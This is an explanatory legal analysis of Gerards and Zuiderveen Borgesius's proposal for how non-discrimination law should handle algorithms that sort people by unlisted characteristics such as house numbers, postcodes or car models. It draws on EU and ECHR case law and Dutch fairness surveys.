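# Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius on protected grounds and algorithmic decision-making

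## The problem: algorithms that sort people by characteristics the law does not list

Non-discrimination law forbids employers, companies and public bodies to treat people worse because of characteristics such as ethnicity, sex or religion, unless an exception applies. These characteristics are called protected grounds, and the lists of them reflect long experience of prejudice and exclusion. Algorithms instead sort people using correlations found in large sets of data. To predict a missed payment or a car accident, an algorithm may use a person's web browser, house number, or some combination of facts that nobody would think of as describing a group.

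Janneke Gerards and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius examined the resulting gap in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Colorado Technology Law Journal, volume 20, issue 1, 2022, pages 1–55). Gerards is a professor of fundamental rights law at Utrecht University, and Zuiderveen Borgesius is a professor of ICT and law at Radboud University in Nijmegen. They discussed a draft at the Privacy Law Scholars Conference in June 2020, and the article appeared on the preprint server arXiv in September 2025.

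Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius ask "What system of non-discrimination law can best be applied to algorithmic decision-making", given that algorithms can sort people by characteristics that have no correlation with ethnicity, gender or any other protected ground. The question is whether legislation should list its grounds exhaustively, as the EU's non-discrimination directives do, or leave the list open. They favour a list that courts can extend, combined with a general possibility of justification. They discuss the European Convention on Human Rights and EU law, and take most of their examples from the private sector. They leave out national law, consumer law, enforcement and, apart from a few remarks, data protection law. The omission of enforcement is a real limit, because a well-drafted right is of little use to someone who cannot find out that a company has breached it.

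### Direct discrimination, indirect discrimination and proxies

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius use "differentiation" as a neutral word for treating people differently, whether or not the treatment is unlawful or unfair. An insurer that charges young drivers more, for example, differentiates. There are two legal approaches to deciding whether it also discriminates.

Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment based on a protected ground, as when a shop refuses to serve a customer because he is a man. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage without an objective justification. Heidary, van der Rest and Custers (2024), in *Discrimination grounds and personalised pricing*, give the example of The Princeton Review, an online tutoring company that set its prices by location. Asian customers were almost twice as likely as others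 to get a higher price.

Location worked there as a proxy, which is a characteristic or combination of characteristics that correlates with a protected ground and can stand in for it. A company can use a proxy on purpose to hide discrimination. But Zuiderveen Borgesius notes in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) that accidental indirect discrimination is probably more common with AI than the intentional kind, and that the legal test depends on the effect of a practice, whatever the intention. An organisation can face a fine even for accidental discrimination, as Zuiderveen Borgesius, Baranowska and colleagues (2024) point out in a primer on European non-discrimination law.

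Software can become biased by copying past decisions. In the 1980s an employee of St George's, a British medical school, wrote a program to imitate the school's human selectors. To match their past choices, he gave negative weights to women and non-white applicants, and the Commission for Racial Equality concluded that the school had discriminated illegally. He set those weights by hand, but a machine-learning system trained on the same decisions could reproduce the bias by using anything in the applications that correlates with sex or ethnicity.

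### One electricity company, two groups

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius distinguish differentiation that harms people with protected characteristics from differentiation that harms no protected group but may still be unfair. They illustrate both with a single hypothetical case.

An electricity company finds a pattern in five years of records. Among customers who drive a certain model of car, live in a certain postcode area and were born between 1981 and 1987, 5% left without a trace, owing €1,000 on average. The company never had to write off a debt from their neighbours with other cars or birth years. It now charges everyone in the group a deposit of €1,000 for a new contract, and charges the neighbours €100.

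If the pattern holds, 50 of every 1,000 customers in the group will default and the company will lose about €50,000, or €50 per customer over five years. The €1,000 deposit is twenty times that. The company cannot tell which 50 will default, so it has to charge everyone enough to cover a defaulter's whole debt. The other 950 customers together deposit €950,000 against debts they will never run up. They presumably get the money back, but a household without €1,000 to spare gets no contract. A surcharge of €50 per customer would have covered the same loss.

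In the first case, Proxy Group 1, 90% of the group have dark skin and 95% of the neighbours are white. The company does not know the group's make-up. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that dark-skinned people run a high risk of paying the large deposit and that white people almost never pay it. The exact risk depends on the number of neighbours, which they do not give. With 1,000 neighbours, and counting everyone as either dark-skinned or white, 900 of the 950 dark-skinned people (95%) pay €1,000, against 100 of the 1,050 white people (just under 10%). With 10,000 neighbours the shares drop to 64% and 1%, which is still a very large disparity.

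The ban on indirect discrimination helps these customers, but the ban on direct discrimination does not, because the company never looked at skin colour. If a customer presents facts from which a court may presume discrimination, here the lopsided make-up of the group, the burden of proof shifts to the company. The company must then show that the deposit serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Limiting bad debt would surely count as a legitimate aim. Necessity looks harder to defend when the expected loss is €50 per person, and a court could well ask why the company did not check each applicant's own payment record.

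Reaching that point is difficult because the customer sees only her own bill. She does not know that Proxy Group 1 exists, let alone who is in it. Even a conscientious company may be unable to check the group's ethnic makeup. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in principle prohibits processing data about ethnicity, so the company may not hold any.

Suppose instead that the group, now called Group 2, has the same ethnic makeup, share of women and mix of ages as the country as a whole. There are still 50 defaulters, an expected loss of €50, and 950 people who pay the deposit but would never default. However, dark-skinned customers no longer pay the deposit more often than white customers. Because no protected group is disadvantaged, no presumption of indirect discrimination arises. The company therefore does not have to justify the deposit, and a customer who can rely only on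 a closed list of grounds has no case.

Group 2 cannot exist as described, because people born from 1981 to 1987 cannot mirror a country's age distribution. Age is also a protected ground in EU law, although the directives cover it only in employment and so would not apply to an electricity contract. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius admit that the hypothetical is far-fetched and say they use it only for analysis. Replacing the birth years with a letter in the house number, while keeping the other stipulations, would fix the example without changing the legal result.

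### Why the deposit can still be unfair to Group 2

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius give three reasons for thinking that such differentiation can be unfair, though they do not claim that it always is.

Differentiation can deepen economic inequality. An American online store charged lower prices in big cities, where a dissatisfied customer could walk to a competitor, than in rural areas, where the nearest shop might be hours away. City dwellers in the United States are richer on average, so richer people generally paid less, probably without anyone at the company intending it. Nothing in the description of Group 2 makes its members poor, but if most of them are, the €1,000 deposit has the same effect, and a bank that notices the same pattern may also charge them more interest. In that case, this seems the weightiest of the three reasons, because the cost falls on people who can least afford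 it and the EU directives do not list poverty as a ground. National constitutions differ on this, and Heidary and colleagues report that wealth and social status are protected characteristics in 11 of the 27 member states.

A second complaint is that some criteria seem irrelevant. Some Dutch insurers charged more for car insurance if the customer's house number included a letter, such as 4A or 20C, presumably because they had found a correlation with accidents in their records. An insurer does not need to know why the correlation exists as long as it predicts claims, but the customer will wonder what a house number has to do with driving. In Radboud University's *Consumers consider price discrimination by insurers to be unfair*, Marvin van Bekkum, who wrote a doctoral thesis on AI in insurance, reports the insurers' explanation that house numbers correlate with things like income or neighbourhood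 crime, and that a very high number may indicate a block of flats. The criterion therefore carries some statistical information, but that does not tell the customer why she in particular should pay more, and she may not be satisfied with the explanation if it means she is charged more because her neighbours are poor.

The last reason is that predictions go wrong for individuals. Alice belongs to Group 2 and has never missed a payment, yet she pays the €1,000 because of what 5% of the group did. It is easy to sympathise with her, but strictly speaking the model makes no error about her, since it gives only a 5% risk. Every general rule also treats some people this way, including the credit checks that Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius think consumers might find reasonable. Misprediction can therefore make a bad rule worse, but it is not enough on its own to distinguish an unfair rule from an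 ordinary one.

### What people say they find unfair

Dutch researchers have measured whether people mind seemingly irrelevant criteria. In *Does everyone have a price?*, Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019) found that people dislike many types of price discrimination. Two later surveys compare the grounds with one another.

Heidary and colleagues surveyed 727 Dutch consumers about 25 grounds on which an online shop might personalise prices. They divided the grounds into five sets of five, each containing both legally prohibited and permitted ones, and randomly assigned each participant to one set. Participants rated statements such as "The use of this ground for setting prices is fair" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

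The other survey is about insurance. In *Discrimination and AI in Insurance*, Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues (2025) asked 999 Dutch adults to rate the fairness of several ways to set a premium, each described in one sentence, on a scale from 1 to 5. In this survey, everyone rated every practice, including the use of a house number with a letter to set the premium.

| Basis for the price | Online shopping, Heidary and colleagues (1–7, midpoint 4) | Car insurance, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues (1–5, midpoint 3) |
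|---|---|---|
| Religion | 2.27 | – |
| Gender | 2.41 | 1.73 |
| Race or ethnicity | 2.44 | – |
| Age | 2.72 | 2.76 |
| Browser type | 2.78 | – |
| Disability | 2.83 | – |
| Location | 3.57 | – |
| Loyalty status | 3.82 | – |
| Odd or even house number | – | 1.45 |
| House number with a letter | – | 1.55 |
| Postcode | – | 2.14 |
| Price of the car | – | 3.17 |
| Driving behaviour (tracker) | – | 3.30 |

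The insurance figures support the claim well. Respondents found using the letter in the house number less fair than using gender, a protected ground, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. They accepted only the price of the car and tracked driving behaviour, both of which are obviously connected to the risk. Respondents also rated how logical each practice was, and these ratings accounted for 84% of the variation in perceived fairness. That figure may overstate the link, because the same people answered both questions about the same sentences, and someone who dislikes a practice may call it illogical for that reason.

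The shopping survey gives more qualified support. Participants rated browser type about as unfair as disability and wanted the law to prohibit it about as much. Still, prohibited grounds as a whole scored 0.43 points lower on fairness than permitted ones, so participants did not treat all grounds alike. The finer rankings are uncertain because only about 145 people rated each ground. Two grounds in different sets have to differ by nearly 0.4 points before chance is an unlikely explanation, and browser type and ethnicity differ by 0.34. The sample was also young (34.6 years on average) and 62.7% female, and the researchers did not tell participants whether a ground would raise or lower the price.

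That omission probably matters for economic inequality. Online shoppers rated income (3.45) and socioeconomic status (3.27) among the less unfair grounds, perhaps because some of them pictured discounts for the poor. The insurance researchers ruled out that reading by describing a life insurer that charges more in poorer neighbourhoods because poorer people die earlier. Respondents rated its fairness at 2.19 out of 5, and the score fell to 1.99 when the researchers added that people with a migration background would, on average, pay more as a result.

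That pair of questions comes close to the contrast between Group 2 and Proxy Group 1. The link with ethnic background made the practice look worse, but most of the disapproval did not depend on it. In law, however, the link may decide whether a customer has a case at all. These opinions don't settle what the law should be. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues remark that many people also dislike paying taxes, and that people may buy policies they call unfair if the price is right. Their sample was also not fully representative. But opinions are the right kind of evidence for the claim at issue, which was that people may experience such criteria as unfair.

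### Where the two categories overlap

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius caution that the two categories overlap outside the hypothetical. In many countries poverty correlates with skin colour, so a rule that makes the poor pay more will often make ethnic minorities pay more as well. Minorities may also suffer more mispredictions, because there is by definition less data about a minority than about the majority, and a pattern that holds for most people may fail within a smaller group. In the Dutch example, if a high house number indicates a block of flats in a poor district where people with a migration background more often live, the insurer's customers are in the position of Proxy Group 1 and can at least try to prove indirect discrimination.

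So the gap in the law may be narrower than Group 2 suggests, though how much narrower is an open question. In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, Sandra Wachter says that what she calls algorithmic groups are rarely linked to existing protected groups in practice. The article offers no count of real cases that could show whether the overlap is frequent or rare.

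## Closed, semi-closed and open systems of non-discrimination law

Whether the customers in Group 2 can challenge their deposit depends on how lawmakers wrote the law. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius classify non-discrimination laws by their lists of protected grounds and exemptions. Each list can be open, closed or something in between, and the same law can combine an open list with a closed one.

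| Type | Protected grounds | Exemptions | European example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully open | None named | Open | Article 20 of the EU Charter |
| Fully closed | Closed list | Closed list | Most EU directives, for direct discrimination |
| Hybrid | Semi-closed list | Open | Article 14 of the European Convention; Article 21 of the EU Charter |
| Hybrid | Closed list | Open | Most EU directives, for indirect discrimination |
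| Hybrid | Closed list | Semi-closed list | Directive 2000/78, for age |

### The European provisions

Article 20 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights provides only that "everyone is equal before the law". In theory it covers unequal treatment based on type of car as well as ethnicity, and a court can accept any good reason for the difference. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law.

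The EU non-discrimination directives are narrower, but they apply to companies through the national laws that member states must pass to implement them. The Racial Equality Directive (2000/43) covers racial or ethnic origin at work and in the supply of goods and services, including housing. The Employment Equality Directive (2000/78) covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only at work. Two more directives cover sex discrimination, one in goods and services (2004/113) and one in employment (2006/54). An online shop that charged Catholics more would not break any of these directives, though it might well break national law.

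The exemptions for direct discrimination are also closed. An employer may, for example, select by ethnicity where it is a "genuine and determining occupational requirement", but cannot rely on a business reason that is not on the list, however good. Indirect discrimination has the same closed list of grounds but an open justification, the test of aim and means that the electricity company would face over Proxy Group 1. Age is different because Directive 2000/78 lets an employer justify even direct discrimination under a general test of this kind. The directive gives examples of what may pass, such as a minimum age for a job.

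Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a Council of Europe treaty rather than an EU one, forbids discrimination "on any ground such as" sex, race, religion and several others, and its list ends with "or other status". The European Court of Human Rights can therefore add grounds, but it reads "other status" in line with the examples, so not every characteristic qualifies. Article 14 also applies only in combination with another Convention right, such as respect for private life. Applicants sue a state, but they can complain that it failed to protect them against a company. Article 21 of the EU Charter, drafted half a century later, has a similar list that adds disability, age, sexual orientation and genetic features.

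### How the Court of Justice reads a closed list

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius criticise closed lists mostly in general terms. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU), which interprets the directives for national courts, has shown in several rulings how rigid such a list can be.

In *Chacón Navas* (2006), a Spanish catering company had dismissed a woman who had been on sick leave for eight months. The Court held that sickness is not the same as disability, and that courts may not add it to the directive's list by analogy. It applied the same reasoning in *Kaltoft* (2014), where a Danish childminder who weighed at least 160 kg believed that his municipality had dismissed him because of his weight. The Court ruled that EU law contains no general ban on discrimination because of obesity, but that obesity can count as a disability if it hinders someone's working life over the long term. Oddly,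 this gives an obese worker who does the job without difficulty less protection than one who struggles with it, although both may face the same prejudice.

The semi-closed list in Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows courts to recognise grounds it does not name. In *I.B. v. Greece* (2013), a Greek company had dismissed an employee with HIV because his colleagues refused to work with him. The European Court of Human Rights treated HIV status as a protected ground and found that the Greek courts had failed to protect him. Chacón Navas might still have lost in Strasbourg, because HIV carries a stigma that most illnesses do not, but the court would not have excluded her illness merely because the list did not name it.

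The Court read the directive more generously in *Coleman* (2008). Sharon Coleman, a legal secretary, said that her employer treated her worse than other parents because her son was disabled. The Court held that the directive protected her even though she was not disabled herself, because it forbids less favourable treatment on the ground of disability, whoever has the disability. The closed list therefore limits the grounds of discrimination, but people can be protected without having the listed characteristic themselves. The Court applied the same idea to ethnicity in *CHEZ* (2015), where a Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district and at 1.70 metres elsewhere. A shopkeeper who was not Roma could also complain. By the same reasoning, the white minority in Proxy Group 1 could rely on the disadvantage to their dark-skinned neighbours.

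Combinations of grounds are harder to deal with. In *Parris* (2016), an Irish pension scheme paid a survivor's pension only if the member had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. David Parris, a lecturer at Trinity College Dublin, was 64 when Ireland began to recognise civil partnerships, and no gay or lesbian member born before 1951 could have met the condition. The Court found no discrimination by sexual orientation, because the age limit applied to everyone, and none by age, because the directive allows age limits in pension schemes. It then held that a rule that discriminates on neither ground alone cannot discriminate on the two combined. Yet only the combination explains why Parris could not qualify, since a younger gay colleague could still enter a partnership in time and a heterosexual colleague of the same age could have married before turning 60.

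*Jyske Finans* (2017) is the most important ruling on proxies. A Danish lender asked a Danish citizen born in Bosnia and Herzegovina for extra proof of identity when he applied for a car loan, because his driving licence showed a birthplace outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association. His partner, born in Denmark, did not have to provide any. The Court found neither direct nor indirect discrimination, reasoning that country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin and that the practice did not disadvantage people of one given ethnic origin. On that reading, a criterion that disadvantaged many minorities was legally safer than one that disadvantaged a single minority.

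### Does the Danish housing ruling loosen the link?

The Court returned to the problem on 18 December 2025 in case C-417/23. Denmark's public housing law singles out deprived neighbourhoods where, for five years, more than half of the residents have been "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants". Landlords in those areas must reduce the share of public family housing, and some have ended tenants' leases to do so. The requirement does not apply to equally deprived areas without such a majority.

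The ruling partly loosens the link. The CJEU explained in a press release, *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), that a criterion covering several ethnic origins can still be "directly or inseparably linked" to ethnic origin, and that indirect discrimination need not affect only one ethnic group. Courts may also consider context, such as the documents lawmakers produced while drafting the criterion. But the Court kept the holding in *Jyske Finans* that nationality or country of birth is not enough on its own.

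De Vries and Ganty (2026), in *Race, Housing, and the Limits of EU Anti-Discrimination Law*, welcome the first point and object to the second. They argue that a single feature, such as a surname, can by itself mark someone as belonging to an ethnic group, and that governments could exploit the gap by choosing formally unprotected criteria. The objection seems right to me as a description of how prejudice works, but a court that accepted it would still need a way to tell when a birthplace functions as an ethnic marker.

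For proxies in commercial algorithms, the change helps mainly with indirect discrimination. If Dutch insurers' house-number rule mostly affects people with a migration background, those customers no longer have to show that they share one ethnic origin. Direct discrimination remains difficult to establish. The Danish law referred explicitly to origin and left a legislative record, but courts usually have no such evidence for a model that combines postcodes with car types.

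National courts can also apply the looser test strictly. On 23 November 2026, Denmark's Supreme Court (Højesteret) decided a case brought by other tenants, from Helsingør. It announced in *Om forskelsbehandling på grund af etnicitet* (2026) that using the "non-Western" criterion was neither direct nor indirect discrimination. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Danish court backs 'ghetto law' evictions, hard line stance on immigration*, the judges considered the criterion neutral and saw no evidence that it put particular ethnic groups at a disadvantage. The decision is hard to reconcile with the EU ruling, which, as de Vries and Ganty read it, left very little room to deny direct discrimination.

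### What lawmakers gain and lose with a list

An advantage of closed lists is that an elected legislature chooses the grounds. When it adds sexual orientation, for example, it publicly commits itself to including gay people. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius think that a court judgment has less symbolic force and less democratic legitimacy. A semi-closed list keeps much of the benefit because the listed grounds serve as benchmarks for new ones, but people may infer that the grounds the legislature left out matter less.

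The democratic argument is weaker for the EU directives than for a national statute. Article 19 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU requires the member states' governments to agree unanimously on such legislation, and it covers only sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. The EU cannot use this article to add obesity or poverty as protected grounds, even if a majority of voters want it to.

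Lists also offer legal certainty. A company can see in advance what it may not do, and a victim can point to the ground in the text. Courts can create similar certainty under an open provision, but only slowly, since they depend on the disputes people bring.

There is less of that certainty when a case involves more than one ground. Lawmakers often write separate exemptions for each ground, for example to let a religious organisation hire people of its own faith. Suppose such an organisation rejects a lesbian Muslim woman because of a prejudice specifically against lesbian Muslims. The exemption for religion was not designed for her case, and a court that has to choose between religion and sexual orientation will misdescribe what happened. Under an open justification, the court does not have to choose and can examine the actual reason for the rejection.

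Rigid exemptions also give people a reason to get around them. An employer who doesn't want staff to wear headscarves can ban all visible religious and political signs. In *Achbita* (2017), the Court of Justice treated such a ban at a Belgian security company as potentially indirect discrimination, so the employer could rely on the open justification.

Public bodies do this as well, sometimes for defensible reasons. Dutch blood banks used to turn away sexually active gay men because of the risk of HIV. Dutch equal treatment law had no exemption for public health, so the rule was illegal if it directly discriminated by sexual orientation. The Equal Treatment Commission, which assessed such complaints at the time, decided that the rule was based on sexual behaviour and therefore discriminated only indirectly, which allowed the Commission to accept the health argument.

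The Court of Justice faced a similar French rule in *Léger* (2015), but applied Article 21 of the Charter, which required no such manoeuvre. It accepted that the rule might discriminate by sexual orientation and asked whether less drastic measures, such as better testing, could protect patients. This approach seems more honest, and probably better for the excluded donors, because the Court openly addressed the discrimination and the evidence for it.

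### Why some grounds are suspect

Even with an open justification, differences in treatment can be harder to justify for some grounds than for others. Lawyers call grounds such as ethnicity, sex and sexual orientation "suspect". The European Court of Human Rights demands "very weighty" reasons for differences based on these grounds, and governments rarely have such reasons.

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius give four reasons for treating some grounds of discrimination as suspect. People cannot help having certain characteristics, and it seems unfair to penalise them for that. Decisions based on some characteristics usually rest on prejudice or crude stereotypes. Some groups are vulnerable and need extra protection. Where a group has a history of exclusion and stigma, old hostility is more likely to influence new decisions.

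Immutability, the idea that people should not suffer for what they cannot change, cannot by itself determine which grounds the law should protect. A conservatoire may select for musical talent, even though nobody chooses to have it. The law also protects religion, which people can change, because nobody should have to give up a conviction so central to who they are.

There is also no clear line between what people choose and what they do not. Human rights law protects holding a belief almost absolutely, but allows more restrictions on expressing it, especially when the expression is further from the core of the belief. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius place same-sex partners living together close to that core. By that standard, the Dutch commission's distinction between sexual orientation and sexual behaviour seems strained, because protecting people's sexual orientation does little for them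 if they may never act on it.

Many scholars prefer to justify protected grounds by reference to prejudice, stigma and vulnerability. These reasons explain why religion belongs on the list and talent does not, but they depend on what a society has come to recognise as prejudice. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius mention obese people, people with low incomes and people with little education as groups whose status is still disputed. Having a letter in one's house number is much further from being recognised as a protected ground, because it has no history of stigma and anyone can move, at least in principle.

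### Equal treatment and non-discrimination

A customer with such a house number therefore gains little from a right to non-discrimination in the strict sense. Under that right, treating people worse on a suspect ground is presumed wrong, and whoever does so has to show that their real reasons are objective, as when a hospital limits breast cancer prevention to women.

A right to equal treatment, by contrast, has almost no moral content of its own, but it lets anyone treated worse than a comparable person ask for a justification, whatever the ground. The insurance customer could use it, as could the owner of a car that the state taxes slightly more than another. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius worry that courts would have to spend time on trivial complaints, but they also see some value in them, because a series of such complaints may reveal a previously unnoticed pattern.

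The wording of a semi-closed list largely leaves courts to decide how broadly it applies. If judges require a new ground to closely resemble the listed ones, the list protects against discrimination and little else. If they accept almost any characteristic as an "other status", it becomes a right to equal treatment, with the listed grounds serving only as examples.

### The preferred system in general theory

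Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that, in theory, the best system combines a semi-closed list of grounds with a semi-closed list of exemptions. The legislature names the most important grounds and the most common exemptions, and courts may add to both. None of the European laws in their table combines the two. Under such a system, the Dutch commission could have called the blood-donation rule direct discrimination and still considered whether the risk of HIV justified it. Parris could have argued that age and sexual orientation together excluded him, and the pension scheme would have had to answer that argument.

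The drawback is that victims of direct discrimination lose the protection of a short, fixed list of exceptions. The Court of Justice has relied on the age provision in Directive 2000/78 to accept compulsory retirement, which gives some reason for caution. Lawmakers would not want courts to accept justifications for ethnic discrimination as readily. Much therefore depends on whether judges in practice demand very weighty reasons for distinctions based on suspect grounds.

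The conclusion predates the debate about algorithms. Gerards compared open and closed lists in a 2008 chapter for a book on Belgium's new anti-discrimination laws, and discussed a "semi-open" system in the Netherlands Journal of Human Rights in 2011. The distinction between equal treatment and non-discrimination comes from a 2013 article by Gerards on Article 14 of the Convention. When Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius apply this theory to AI, they keep the semi-closed list of grounds but replace the semi-closed exemptions with a fully open justification.

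## The proposal: an extendable list of grounds with open justification

For algorithmic decisions, Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius recommend a law that names the main protected grounds, lets courts add others, and lets an organisation defend any difference in treatment if it has a good enough reason.

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius leave out the example exemptions that their general theory includes, because they think nobody could write a useful set for AI. A shop may use an algorithm to set prices, a police force to decide where to patrol, and a hospital to diagnose disease. An exemption precise enough to guide the shop would be useless to the hospital, and one broad enough for both would simply permit whatever is reasonable. Fixed exemptions can work in the EU directives because each directive covers few grounds and few areas of life.

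This is a good argument against listing exemptions in one law for everything, but not against listing them for car insurance alone. Accordingly, Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius say that an open justification is the only workable option if lawmakers choose to deal with AI through general non-discrimination law.

### Four arguments for the extendable list

Courts can compare an algorithm's criterion with the listed grounds. If the criterion reflects prejudice or crude stereotypes as they do, the company needs weighty reasons for using it. This comparison works for a criterion such as a foreign-sounding surname, but it is much less helpful for a combination of car model, postcode and birth year, since nobody holds a stereotype about the people that combination describes.

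A customer could also challenge the letter in her house number directly, without having to connect it to a listed ground. Customers in Proxy Group 1 would then not have to prove the ethnic make-up of a group they cannot see. But unless somebody proves the link with ethnicity, the court has no basis for demanding very weighty reasons, so the company could defend what is in effect an ethnic disadvantage under the milder standard that applies to car models. The customer would also still have to find out which criterion the company used.

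The third argument concerns people like Alice, who has never missed a payment but has to pay the €1,000 deposit. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest that she could complain that the company treats unequal cases equally, because it treats her like the 5% who default. The European Court of Human Rights accepts complaints of this form. In *Thlimmenos v. Greece* (2000), the Greek authorities had refused to appoint a man as a chartered accountant because of a criminal conviction, ignoring that he was convicted for refusing, as a Jehovah's Witness, to wear a military uniform. But his case depended on religion, which is a listed ground, whereas Alice can point only to her payment record. The company cannot distinguish her from a future defaulter without looking at that record, so her complaint is a better argument for a right to have it considered than for a ban on predictions. A fully open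 provision would also help her as much as a semi-closed list.

The last argument is that courts could recognise new grounds, such as socioeconomic status. The benchmarks do help here, since Article 14 of the Convention and Article 21 of the EU Charter both mention "property" and "social origin". A handbook by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and the Strasbourg court also relates social origin to poverty and homelessness. If most of Group 2 are poor, a court would need to go only slightly beyond these existing grounds to protect them.

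Legislatures can take that step too. *Non-discrimination law in Europe* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Baranowska and colleagues, 2024) reports that French law already covers economic vulnerability as a protected ground and that Austrian law covers social standing. But judges need years of similar cases to establish a new ground. That can work for a lasting problem such as poverty, but a group created by one company's model may disappear when the model is next updated.

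### What the company would have to prove

Suppose Alice sues under such a law. She shows that the company charges her €1,000 and her neighbours €100. The company then has to prove that:

1. the deposit serves a legitimate aim;
2. the deposit helps to achieve that aim;
3. the deposit is necessary for it;
4. the disadvantage to customers is in reasonable proportion to the aim.

A more suspect criterion requires more convincing reasons. Group 2 has the same ethnic make-up and share of women as the country, so the court would probably apply a mild standard.

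Showing a legitimate aim is the easy part of the justification. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2026) says in *Equality, artificial intelligence, algorithms and automated decisions*, slides for a lecture to lawyers, that a judge would probably accept even profit.

The deposit helps only if the pattern is real. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius assume that it is, but a court could not. Few people in a single postcode area will drive the same model of car and have been born within the same seven years. Suppose there are 40 and two defaulted, which gives the 5%. If 1% of all the company's customers default, a random group of 40 has about a 6% chance of containing two or more defaulters. A company that searched through 1,000 such groups would therefore expect to find about 60 with two or more defaulters by chance alone. To be convincing, the company would have to show that the pattern also holds among customers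 whose records it did not use to find the pattern.

The company would not have to show why the pattern exists, so the Dutch insurers could pass this step with their house numbers.

Necessity is harder to show, as it was for Proxy Group 1, because the expected loss is only €50 per person and the company could check applicants' own payment records. It could also ask for payment in advance, or spread the loss over all its customers, which would cost each of the 1,000 members and 10,000 neighbours less than €5.

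How long the company holds the deposit also matters. At 2% interest, a household with savings loses about €104 if the company keeps its €1,000 for five years, but only €20 if the company returns it after one. A one-year deposit is therefore cheaper for that household than a €50 surcharge, but a household without savings can't pay the deposit.

The slides give two factors for judging whether a price difference between customers is proportionate: the type of product (supermarket goods or caviar) and the size of the difference (25% or 1%). Both count against the electricity company, because electricity is a necessity and Alice's deposit is ten times her neighbours'.

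A Dutch case shows that companies can still win. In 2014 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights advised Dazure, a life insurer that used postcodes to set premiums because people with lower incomes die earlier on average. According to the primer by Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, the Institute applied the test and found that the practice disadvantaged people with a migration background, but considered it justified. Two academic experts had confirmed that income predicts life expectancy, and the Institute saw no equally practical alternative that avoided the disadvantage. The electricity company could likewise argue that checking payment records takes longer than looking up a postcode.

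Alice has a stronger case than Dazure's customers had. There are known reasons why poorer people die earlier, but nobody has explained how her car is related to her bills, and electricity is harder to do without than life insurance. A €1,000 deposit held for five years therefore looks hard to defend, though a deposit that the company returns after a year of on-time payments might be justified. Under such a law, Group 2 could get better terms and still pay more than the neighbours.

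### A general clause in national law

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius want lawmakers to keep the specific laws that already forbid discrimination. This largely addresses the worry that an open justification would weaken existing protection. An employer who rejects applicants because of their ethnicity would still have to rely on the short list of exemptions in the Racial Equality Directive. The new provision would be a safety net for cases that the specific laws miss, or that companies have arranged to fall outside them.

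Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius advise against merely adding grounds or exemptions to closed lists. That seems right, since a ban on using house numbers would leave the next insurer free to use phone models. They also oppose a general equal treatment law that applies only to AI, mainly because it would not fit their theory of how to choose a system. A more practical reason is that, under such a law, Alice could demand a justification if machine learning had found the pattern, but not if an employee had found it with a spreadsheet.

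Article 14 of the Convention and Article 21 of the Charter have extendable lists of grounds, but they would be of limited use to her. Under Article 14, she would first have to go through the national courts, then complain about the state and link her electricity contract to another Convention right. Protocol 12 to the Convention removes the need for that link, but only 20 states had ratified it by October 2020. The Charter applies only where a case involves EU law, and it applies between private parties only in certain circumstances.

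Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius therefore ask national legislators to consider a general clause, in the constitution or a statute, that people can invoke directly in national courts against both public and private bodies. Some countries already have an extendable list of grounds, such as Article 1 of the Dutch constitution, which ends with a phrase that covers any other ground. But these constitutional rights mainly bind the government, and the insurers who used house numbers were private companies. Binding such companies too would restrict their freedom to choose their contracts and prices, which would presumably cause most of the political resistance. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius concede that introducing the clause may be a major challenge.

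### If any ground counts, what is the list for?

The proposal contains an unaddressed tension. In the general theory, a new ground has to resemble the listed ones, and a letter in a house number does not. If courts applied this requirement strictly, they would reject claims from the insurance customers in the article's opening example and from Group 2. Yet when Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius discuss AI, they say that people could directly challenge the use of a postcode or car brand, and that organisations must be able to justify all AI-driven differentiation.

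The two positions are compatible if any criterion is enough to bring a case and resemblance affects only how strictly the court examines the reasons. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius probably intend this. Their model list ends with "any other ground", which is broader than the "other status" of Article 14.

On that reading, however, the proposal is very close to a fully open provision with examples. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius reject a fully open list of grounds partly because companies might have to justify every AI-driven difference in treatment, but their proposal has the same consequence. Courts could still use the examples to decide when to be strict, but a company would not know from them whether it may use browser types.

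Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius accept that their system does not offer a high level of legal certainty and that critics may find it too flexible. They reply that it protects people adequately and has symbolic and democratic value. The democratic value is real for the grounds that the legislature lists, but weaker for unlisted ones such as house numbers and browser types, where judges would decide nearly everything.

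They say less about the burden on courts and companies. In the general theory they worried that an open right to equal treatment would fill the courts with trivial complaints, but they do not discuss this problem for AI, where it is surely larger. A web shop with personalised prices may treat thousands of customers differently in a day, and could have to justify each criterion it uses.

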